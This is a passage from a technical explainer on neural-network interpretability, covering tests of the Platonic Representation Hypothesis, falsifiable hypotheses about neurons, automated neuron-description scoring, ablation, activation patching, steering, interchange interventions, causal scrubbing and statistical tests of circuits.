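Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used such scores to support the hypothesis that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, and a sufficiently capable model of either should recover the reality behind them. They expect convergence because fewer representations suit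 many tasks than suit a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by nearest-neighbour overlap. Models that did well on a range of visual tasks were more similar to one another than weak models were. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, using each item's ten nearest neighbours. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures. The highest score was 0.16, which means that an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten were shared, compared with 0.1 out of ten by chance. They leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

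Their mathematical argument assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the world, which they acknowledge is not true of real data. A photograph cannot express "I believe in the freedom of speech", for instance. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately with a particular family of methods learn the same representations up to a rotation if their data depict the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it. Ordinary language models do not necessarily meet these conditions.

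### What later tests found

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objected early on that most of the evidence was observational and coarse. In 2026, several groups repeated the measurements with better baselines.

Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

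Shi and colleagues show that the correction may have removed the CKA trend. When they correct the highest score over all layers, the amount subtracted depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that agree best. In one family of language models, which had only three sizes, this turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they chose the layers in advance, the trend kept its sign in all four families. But it also depended on how they prepared the activations. In one family, leaving out the step that caps extreme values reversed the trends for both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges, and the evidence for the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap is weaker than it first appeared.

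The number of inputs makes an even bigger difference. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions instead of 1,024. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection does not destroy agreement in general. In a small collection, both models may give a car the same neighbours because there are few other cars. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose, while the language model's can be captions about the same make.

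When Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the captions is not the whole explanation.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) counts shared neighbours but gives them less weight when the two models disagree about their distance. When a 1% mismatch reduced a neighbour's weight by almost two thirds, only about 6% of the original score remained. Any stricter rule lowers the score, but the score's increase with model size also faded. The paper reports that models agree on a global structure too, the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. However, according to Shi and colleagues,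 about 88% of the links that two models share just join an input to its nearest neighbour.

Koepke and colleagues found that, among newer language models, agreement with vision models levels off as scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rise. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. When they used careful human-written captions, the correlation between agreement and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66, and 0.59 after they shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. They found no significant correlation with scores in mathematics.

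Herbst and colleagues also report overlap scores that serve as reference points. On the original Wikipedia data, a recent vision model and a recent language model scored 0.143, while two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. With better captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP, which was trained specifically to match pictures with captions. Matching pictures with captions therefore does not require a high overlap.

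### Moving a direction between models

Some of the best evidence that different networks share structure comes from measuring how changes to a layer affect a model's output. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated, for each word, the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. Across language models from different families, CKA between these sets of directions reached 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Much of this agreement was already present in the vectors the models use to score output words, for which CKA was 0.64.

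They then fitted a rotation between two models on some of the words and used it to transfer directions for other words. Between language models, the rotation kept 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. They also took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a model trained only on text and added it to the image representation in a vision–language model. The vision–language model then answered "elephant" when given a photograph of a dog. Because that model had been trained on pictures paired with text, they repeated the test on image classifiers trained without text, and the transfer worked there too.

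*Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) points out that two representations may become more alike, or may stay different and only become easier to translate with a learned map. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so its success in aligning two representations is evidence that they are alike, at least for the directions associated with common objects, though not for everything the models represent. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no linear map fully aligns existing vision and language representations, and that larger models will not remove the mismatch because it comes from the data.

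Current evidence supports the view that different networks' representations partly converge, mostly on broad categories, but not that they converge on a single model of the world. Even complete agreement would not show that the shared model is correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations, and shuffling cannot rule out correlations that occur in both pictures and captions.

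### How to read a high or low score

A high score supports the claim that two layers arrange the tested inputs similarly, in the respects the measure takes into account. The score should be well above that for shuffled inputs and remain high when outliers are removed. Reports of nearest-neighbour overlap should also give k and the number of inputs, since 0.14 among a thousand captions and 0.14 among a million indicate very different degrees of agreement. A high score does not show that the two networks run the same algorithm.

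A low score shows that the arrangements differ in those respects, but not that the layers contain different information or that the networks behave differently. The two small networks have a CKA of 0.04 and give the same answer to every possible input.

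## Turning an observation into a claim that can fail

Maps, synthesised images, probes and similarity scores can all suggest how a network works. To test such a suggestion, a researcher has to turn it into a claim that some observation could contradict. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers too often stop before this step.

### The feeling of understanding

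A striking picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network accurately, so the feeling is not evidence that it does. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture seems. In their view, much work assumes without checking that the method shows something real about the network and that the examples shown are typical. Their case studies are research on single neurons and on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision.

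Offert describes how Gabriel Goh synthesised images for a classifier that Yahoo had built to detect pornography. The images that the classifier rated least pornographic looked like pleasant landscapes with hills and streams. Goh concluded that Yahoo had most likely trained it on such scenes as examples of harmless pictures. This explanation was plausible, but outsiders could not check it because Yahoo had released the classifier without its training data.

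Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state a null outcome, which is what they would see if the idea were wrong. They also want a measured quantity, because people inspecting pictures by eye can too easily pick the ones that fit. Researchers should also report where any examples fall in the full range of activations. "This unit detects dogs" might then become "on 1,000 randomly chosen new photographs, this unit separates dogs from everything else better than 95% of the units in its layer do". A unit that only looked like a dog detector by luck would have about one chance in 20 of passing.

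### From a vague idea to a strong hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond much more to one feature than to others. They begin with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN stands for deep neural network). This claim cannot fail, because nobody can say what it would mean for these neurons not to be the foundation. Another version can fail but is still weak: "If feature selectivity is important, we should find feature-selective neurons." It is weak because some selective neurons will turn up by chance, and they could exist without mattering to the network.

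A better version predicts that ablating selective neurons (removing their contribution) will lower accuracy. The strongest version also predicts on which pictures accuracy will fall and by how much. For example, ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, and ablating more selective neurons should lower it more. The strongest version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread over many units. If so, removing a "curve" direction should do more damage than ablating single units.

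The rival matters because several units may carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a unit in a language model that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating the unit's output hardly changed the model's predictions. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends ablating directions instead of units, since tests on single units would understate a feature's importance.

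Stating a hypothesis in advance doesn't guarantee that it can fail. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, listed several hypotheses about features in the language model GPT-2 small. One was that the features would be necessary for the model's answers, contribute to them, or merely correlate with them, which covers every possible result. Another, which could have turned out false, was that moderately selective features would affect the answers at least as much as extremely selective ones.

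### Room for exploration

Leavitt and Morcos accept that intuition is an indispensable first step, and they add that the method that suggests an idea need not be the one that tests it. Nobody could have stated a hypothesis about the "fin" of spaces in the maps of a small language model before seeing it, for example. On this view, such demands need not stifle early research, because researchers can explore freely provided that they then test what they found on new data.

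This reply seems right, but papers should then report how many ideas the researchers tried. If each wrong idea has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a test, two or three out of 50 will probably pass.

### A ladder of claims

Suppose the photographs that most activate a unit in a scene classifier all show beds. This could lead to several claims, each of which says more about the network than the one before:

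| Claim | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The unit responds to beds. | In new photographs, the unit is often inactive when there is a bed, or active when there is none. |
| The layer encodes whether there is a bed. | Several kinds of probe, all with plenty of data, predict beds no better than guessing. |
| The network uses this information. | Removing the information from the layer changes none of the network's answers. |
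| The network scores "bedroom" by adding up separate evidence for beds, lamps and curtains. | Removing the evidence for a lamp lowers the score only if there is also a bed. |

The second claim can be true even if the first is false. In the four-input network, no single unit responds to "exactly one input is on", but the hidden layer encodes it. One ablation also doesn't settle the third claim if another part of the network can take over the function of the ablated part.

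Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw similar distinctions, largely from the history of neuroscience. They treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit, as itself a hypothesis. They distinguish information that is present in a network from information the network uses, and evidence that a part matters from evidence of what it does. How the parts work together is a further question. All of these inferences depend on how the researcher measures.

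An experiment can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs the bird's singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. According to Hu and colleagues, the sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect does not reveal what the region itself does. To establish a part's role, they recommend stating which operation it performs and working out which quantities an intervention should and should not change.

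An experiment on mice shows how to test the way parts work together. While a mouse waits to move, activity in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, the activity there quickly returned to its previous pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the wait. This supports the view that either half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

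Hu and colleagues intend their principles to be used repeatedly rather than as a checklist. For example, if retrained networks carry out the same algorithm with different units, the researcher should reconsider whether units were the right thing to describe. Hu and colleagues argue for the framework using examples, but do not test whether following it leads to better explanations.

### Scoring a description of a neuron

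A written description of a neuron, such as "responds to the names of months", is a claim on the lowest rung of the ladder, and a computer can score it. The standard method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description. A second copy of GPT-4 then uses only the description to predict the activation at each token of some test passages, a step called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Each description was based on the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024).

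The detection score is an alternative that takes less compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give a model the description of a feature and ask which whole passages activate the feature. The score is the share of passages the model classifies correctly.

These scores can rank two descriptions differently. Imagine a neuron whose activation is 10 on the word "bank" when it means the side of a river, and zero otherwise. The test set has ten passages of ten tokens each. Four mention a river bank, two mention a bank that lends money, one is about a river but does not contain "bank", and three are about something else. One description is "the word 'bank'", and the other is "passages about rivers". Suppose that, given the second description, the simulator predicts an activation of 10 on every token of the five river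 passages.

| Description | Simulation score (correlation) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" | 0.81 | 80% |
| Passages about rivers | 0.20 | 90% |

The first description gets a high correlation even though a third of the activations it predicts do not occur. EleutherAI, a research group, likewise criticises simulation because a description that is too broad can still score well. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so halving every prediction would not change the score. Detection does not test which token activates the neuron, which is why the second description does so well.

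Both scores depend on the passages chosen for comparison. If the six passages that do not activate the neuron came at random from the web, they would probably not mention lenders or other rivers. Both descriptions would then get a perfect detection score, and the correlation for the first would be 1.

To catch descriptions like "passages about rivers", Paulo and colleagues also use a score called fuzzing. They take passages that activate the feature, highlight either the words it activates on or random ones, and ask a model which passages are highlighted correctly. Across 600 features from sparse autoencoders, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.70 with simulation, while detection had one of 0.44. The scores therefore measure somewhat different things, and reporting just one may favour a particular kind of description.

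OpenAI scored descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, reached 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A low score may mean that the description is bad or that the neuron has no short description. As a null comparison, Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders with random weights. Descriptions of neurons scored only slightly higher than these, while descriptions of features from trained autoencoders scored much higher.

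### How a high score can hide errors

Neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. Mixing in strongly activating passages, as OpenAI did, reduces the compute needed for scoring, but it can hide most of what a neuron does.

The unit described earlier had an activation of 9 for 20 photographs of dogs, 3 for 2,000 photographs of carpets, and zero for the rest of a collection of 50,000. Suppose its description is "dogs", and the simulator predicts 9 for every dog and zero for everything else. The correlation is 0.99 on a sample of the 20 dogs and 20 random photographs, one of which shows a carpet, but 0.29 on the whole collection. The description misses the carpets, and the mixed sample gives almost no sign of this.

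Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's descriptions more strictly. They took each description to mean that the neuron activates on all texts that mention the concept, and only on those. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates. Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons to test whether the neurons carried the concept to the model's output, and found little or no effect.

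A description that allows exceptions is hard to refute unless the exceptions are listed, even if "all and only" seems a harsh reading of a short phrase. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, because its statements have an exact meaning.

The choice of examples also affects the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the examples with the strongest activations were concise but failed on weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range gave better average scores but made some descriptions too broad to be useful.

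### Describing what a neuron does to the output

Predicting a neuron's activations perfectly would not establish its purpose. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences.

OpenAI's own ablation score partly addresses this. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes, then compares this with the change from using the neuron's average activation throughout:

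score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

If the predicted activations change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used correlation. The score measures only whether the predictions are accurate enough to stand in for the neuron, and does not describe the neuron's effect.

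Paulo and colleagues describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. To test a description, they increase the feature's activation while the model writes, and check whether the resulting text makes the description less surprising to another model. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words to do with reputation, although no simple description fitted the inputs that activated it (its detection score was only 0.6). Comparing features this way requires interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes a model produce the same words every time, which is easy to describe but reveals little. At equal strength, features from a trained autoencoder had more interpretable effects than random features.

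*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests how well descriptions match the inputs that activate a feature and how well they match the feature's effect on the output. Combining strongly activating inputs with two output-based methods gave the best results on both tests. A description based only on inputs or only on outputs can be correct but incomplete.

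### Agents that run their own experiments

In the standard method, the model that writes the description has no way to get further evidence. OpenAI got better scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its description based on the neuron's activations on them. MAIA, a system built by Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues in 2024, lets a model design whole experiments on units in vision networks. The model can look at the images that activate a unit most, generate new ones or edit existing ones, and use the results to plan the next experiment. To test whether a unit detects dogs, for example, it can remove the dog from a photograph and check whether the activation falls.

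Atkinson and Feucht report a test on artificial neurons with known correct descriptions. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models. A coordinating agent directs other agents that extract features with a sparse autoencoder and explain them, repeatedly testing and refining their work.

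Agents can look for cases, such as the lenders and carpets, that a fixed set of examples leaves out. But an agent that keeps revising a description until it scores well is also searching for one that fits its tests, so the final version needs testing on new examples.

### Does a network need its selective units?

Pictures of units that respond to one kind of object invite the claim that these units are especially important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a measure of class selectivity:

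selectivity = (m1 − m2) / (m1 + m2)

m1 is the unit's highest average activation for any class, and m2 is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Morcos and colleagues set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error increased. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity was hardly related to the increase (a rank correlation of 0.095). In one for small colour photographs, removing more selective units tended to increase the error less (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers. They warned that studying selective units, or the inputs that activate them most, may be misleading.

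Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They ablated a unit that responded to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally large classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the overall loss, but found that it did predict the loss in the worst-affected class. The two groups' results are compatible, and researchers who hypothesise that a unit is important have to specify whether they mean important to overall accuracy or to particular classes.

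Ablation has another limitation here. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They stated in advance that reducing selectivity should raise accuracy if selectivity is harmful, lower it if selectivity is necessary, and leave it unchanged if selectivity is irrelevant.

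In a network trained on 200 kinds of object, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary network, and it fell once selectivity dropped below 0.10. In a second network, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested.

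Selectivity might only have moved from single units to directions, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of units and found that these had become less selective too. Their results are good evidence that image classifiers can work well with much less selectivity than they normally learn. It is less clear that selectivity itself is harmful, because the added term may also change other things about training. They also left out the output layer, which has to be selective to name a class.

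Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, later tracked selectivity in a larger network, ResNet-50, over 90 passes through its training data. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply and then fell within a few passes. Strongly suppressing it from the start clearly lowered accuracy, but suppressing it just as strongly from the second pass onwards made little difference. The selective units in these layers of the finished network may therefore be largely left over from a stage when they were useful. The last layers, however, remained highly selective, and ablating their selective units did more damage than ablating random ones.

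Munigety's experiment suggests that selectivity can be a poor guide in language models too. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on a late layer and found features that responded strongly to particular names. As predicted, the most selective features did not have the largest effects; the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. The model's preference for the correct name averaged 3.73, and ablating one feature reduced it by about 0.7. With 15 features ablated, the model was still right 98% of the time, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the features' effect on the scores behind the answers. When Munigety reworded the prompts or used new names, the features' effects weakened considerably, even where their activations had hardly changed.

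## Testing an explanation by changing the network's activations

Researchers test whether a network uses the information in a unit or direction by changing the activations and letting the later layers run as usual. The result depends on the replacement values.

### Ablation

Zero ablation sets an activation to 0 for every input. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which removes the activation's variation across inputs but keeps its average contribution to later layers.

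In the four-input network, h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 is 1 only when both are on, and the output is y = h1 − 2h2. The mean of h2 is 0.25, since it is 1 for one input out of four. The two kinds of ablation give different results (the table leaves out the final ReLU, which would turn −0.5 into 0):

| Input | Normal output | h2 set to 0 | h2 set to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
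| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Zeroing h2 changes only the output for (1,1), because h2 is already 0 for the other inputs. Setting it to its mean changes all four outputs, which could give the false impression that h2 is necessary for every input. Zero is the better baseline here because it is the unit's usual value. For a unit whose activation always lies between 5 and 6, setting it to zero would change the activation far more than setting it to the mean.

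A third option is resampling, which replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another input chosen at random. The replacement is then at least a value the unit really takes, unlike 0.25 for h2.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one saved from an input that differs in the property of interest. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for comparison. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt with one activation replaced by its saved value. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation carries information about the location that later layers can use.

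A common measure is the logit difference (LD), here the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome":

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

One can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and measure how much of the preference for "Paris" disappears. The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose two attention heads both pass on the location and either one is enough. Restoring one in the corrupted run brings back "Paris", but corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing. If both heads are necessary, restoring one does not bring back "Paris", but corrupting one removes it.

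Patching can also create a state that no input produces. In the four-input network, the hidden point is (2,1) for the input (1,1) and (1,0) for the input (0,1). Patching h2 from (0,1) into (1,1) gives the hidden point (2,0) and an output of 2, which is wrong for both inputs. Patching both units gives (1,0) and an output of 1, the correct answer for (0,1). But that patch replaces the whole hidden layer, so it can't be used to learn what each unit does separately.

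### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the representation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and the direction is often the difference in mean activations between inputs with and without a property. Researchers can also steer individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that encode which state a city is in, and changed the model's answers about state capitals by steering those neurons.

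Successful steering does not show that the network normally works this way. In the network with four possible input pairs, the average hidden point is (1, 0) when exactly one input is on and (1, 0.5) otherwise. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0, −0.5). Adding this to the hidden points for (0,0) and (1,1) changes both outputs from 0 to 1, as intended, but moves the hidden points to (0, −0.5) and (2, 0.5). No input pair produces either point, and the first is impossible because a ReLU unit cannot have a negative activation.

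### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether part of a network represents a particular variable in a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm and matches each of its variables to some units or directions in the network. They choose two inputs, a base and a source, and run the algorithm on the base with one variable set to the value it has for the source. They then run the network on the base, replace the matching activations with those from the source, and check whether the network gives the same output as the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which it does.

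Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the swap as

ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D) A(h base) + D A(h source)]

Here A re-expresses the activations in terms of the proposed variables, D selects the variable to swap, and A⁻¹ converts the result back into activations.

Suppose the proposed algorithm for the four-input network has two variables, "either" (1 if at least one input is on) and "both" (1 if both are on), and computes its answer as "either" − "both". The obvious match is "either" to h1 and "both" to h2. With (1,1) as the base and (0,1) as the source, replacing h2 with its value from the source should give 1 − 0 = 1, but the network outputs 2. This swap gives the predicted output for only 10 of the 16 possible base–source pairs.

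If we match "either" to h1 − h2 instead, the swap sets h2 to 0 and keeps h1 − h2 at 1, so h1 becomes 1. The output is now 1, as predicted, and all 16 pairs agree. The low accuracy came from matching "either" to the wrong direction, not from an error in the algorithm.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the early methods, since researchers had to decide which matches to test and could miss the right one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns A by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. Geiger (2025) treats patching, steering, DAS and several other methods as cases of one general theory, causal abstraction. Perfect accuracy does not single out one algorithm, since "count minus twice both" also passes the test, with h1 and h2 as its variables.

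### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation by replacing activations that, if the explanation is right, can be replaced without changing the network's behaviour. For example, if a unit carries only one property of the input, its activation can be replaced with its activation on any other input that has that property. For parts that the explanation leaves out, the replacement can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements together, choosing inputs at random for the different parts, and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

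One explanation of the four-input network is that h1 represents the number of inputs that are on and h2 represents whether both are on. Under this explanation, when the input is (0,1), we can replace h1 with its value for (1,0) and h2 with its value for (0,0). The output is still 1, and every other replacement this explanation permits also gives the correct output.

Now suppose the explanation is that h1 represents only whether any input is on. We may then replace the value of h1 for (0,1) with its value for (1,1), since both have an input on, but this gives an output of 2. Over the four inputs and all permitted replacements, a third of the outputs are wrong, so the explanation fails. Ablating h1 would not have distinguished between the two explanations because both imply that h1 matters.

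Causal scrubbing is the strictest of these tests, because an explanation can fail for what it omits as well as for what it gets wrong. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues apply it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* to hypotheses about the information in every part of a model and how the model combines it. A wrong explanation can still pass, because errors in different parts can cancel out. Each replacement activation comes from a real input, but the combination may never occur naturally.

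### Measuring a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes a circuit, or set of connected parts, to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". This task, which Munigety also used, is called indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others pass on where the repeated name is, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the end of the sentence.

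Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Arora and colleagues define the first two with a measure m, such as the average logit difference:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

m(circuit) is measured with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, m(rest) with the circuit mean-ablated, and m(nothing) with both mean-ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0 because the rest of the model should be unable to do the task. A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts.

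Arora and colleagues came close to perfect faithfulness scores with about 200 MLP neurons on a task in which Llama 3.1 8B has to match a verb to its subject ("The parents are"). But faithfulness is a ratio of averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the logit difference is always 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit that gives 7 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest has a faithfulness of exactly 1, although it is off by 3 on every prompt.

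### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoid this problem by averaging the size of the gap between circuit and model on each prompt, so a lower score is better. They also turned the three criteria into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
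- Independence: without the circuit, the rest of the model performs no better on prompts that the full model handles well than on others. More precisely, the two sets of scores are statistically independent.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

Researchers applied these tests to two circuits hard-coded into small transformers and four already discovered in trained ones. The induction circuit continues repeated phrases, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in code documentation. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

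| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that fail every test, greater-than and IOI, come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, without making either circuit less faithful.

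Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it means only that the data did not contradict the ideal. A small sample makes passing more likely, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass. A circuit could also pass the equivalence test by doing much better than the model on half the prompts and much worse on the other half.

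Two less strict tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the test of sufficiency, the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. The test of partial necessity checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

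The effect of removing a circuit also depended on which activations replaced the original ones. When the replacements came from a similar prompt with key words changed, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This strange result did not occur with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

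### How the corruption and the metric affect the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated several published patching experiments with different methods. An earlier study had corrupted prompts about facts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. When Zhang and Nanda added noise, they also found a clear peak in the effect of patching MLP layers, around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, the peak almost disappeared.

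Noise may disrupt the network's normal workings as well as remove information. In the IOI task, the name movers normally give the correct name 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer, the name movers switched their attention to "John" but otherwise behaved normally. When noise was used instead, they divided their attention between the names, 26% to one and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers then had an effect of only 0.49 on the scale above, compared with 1.04 when the name was changed.

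Probability is a poor measure for finding heads that lower the score of the correct name. After the change of name, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as important. One of the two heads known to hurt performance lowered it by 0.022 and was missed, although measuring the logit difference revealed both.

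The results also depend on which words are corrupted. Patching missed most of the name movers when the second "John" was changed, but almost every method found all three when the two earlier names were changed. Patching several MLP layers at once can also exaggerate a peak. In the experiments on facts, patching the layers together had 1.4 to 1.75 times the effect of patching them separately and adding up the results.

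Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise, using the logit difference, trying different words to corrupt, and patching single layers first.

### When later layers compensate

Ablation can understate a part's importance if later parts compensate for its loss. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and a later head that is normally inactive adds 2 when the first is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by only 1.

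A researcher can measure the first head's direct effect by holding the later head at its original activation while ablating the first. The score then falls by the full 3. Ablating both heads would also lower it by 3.

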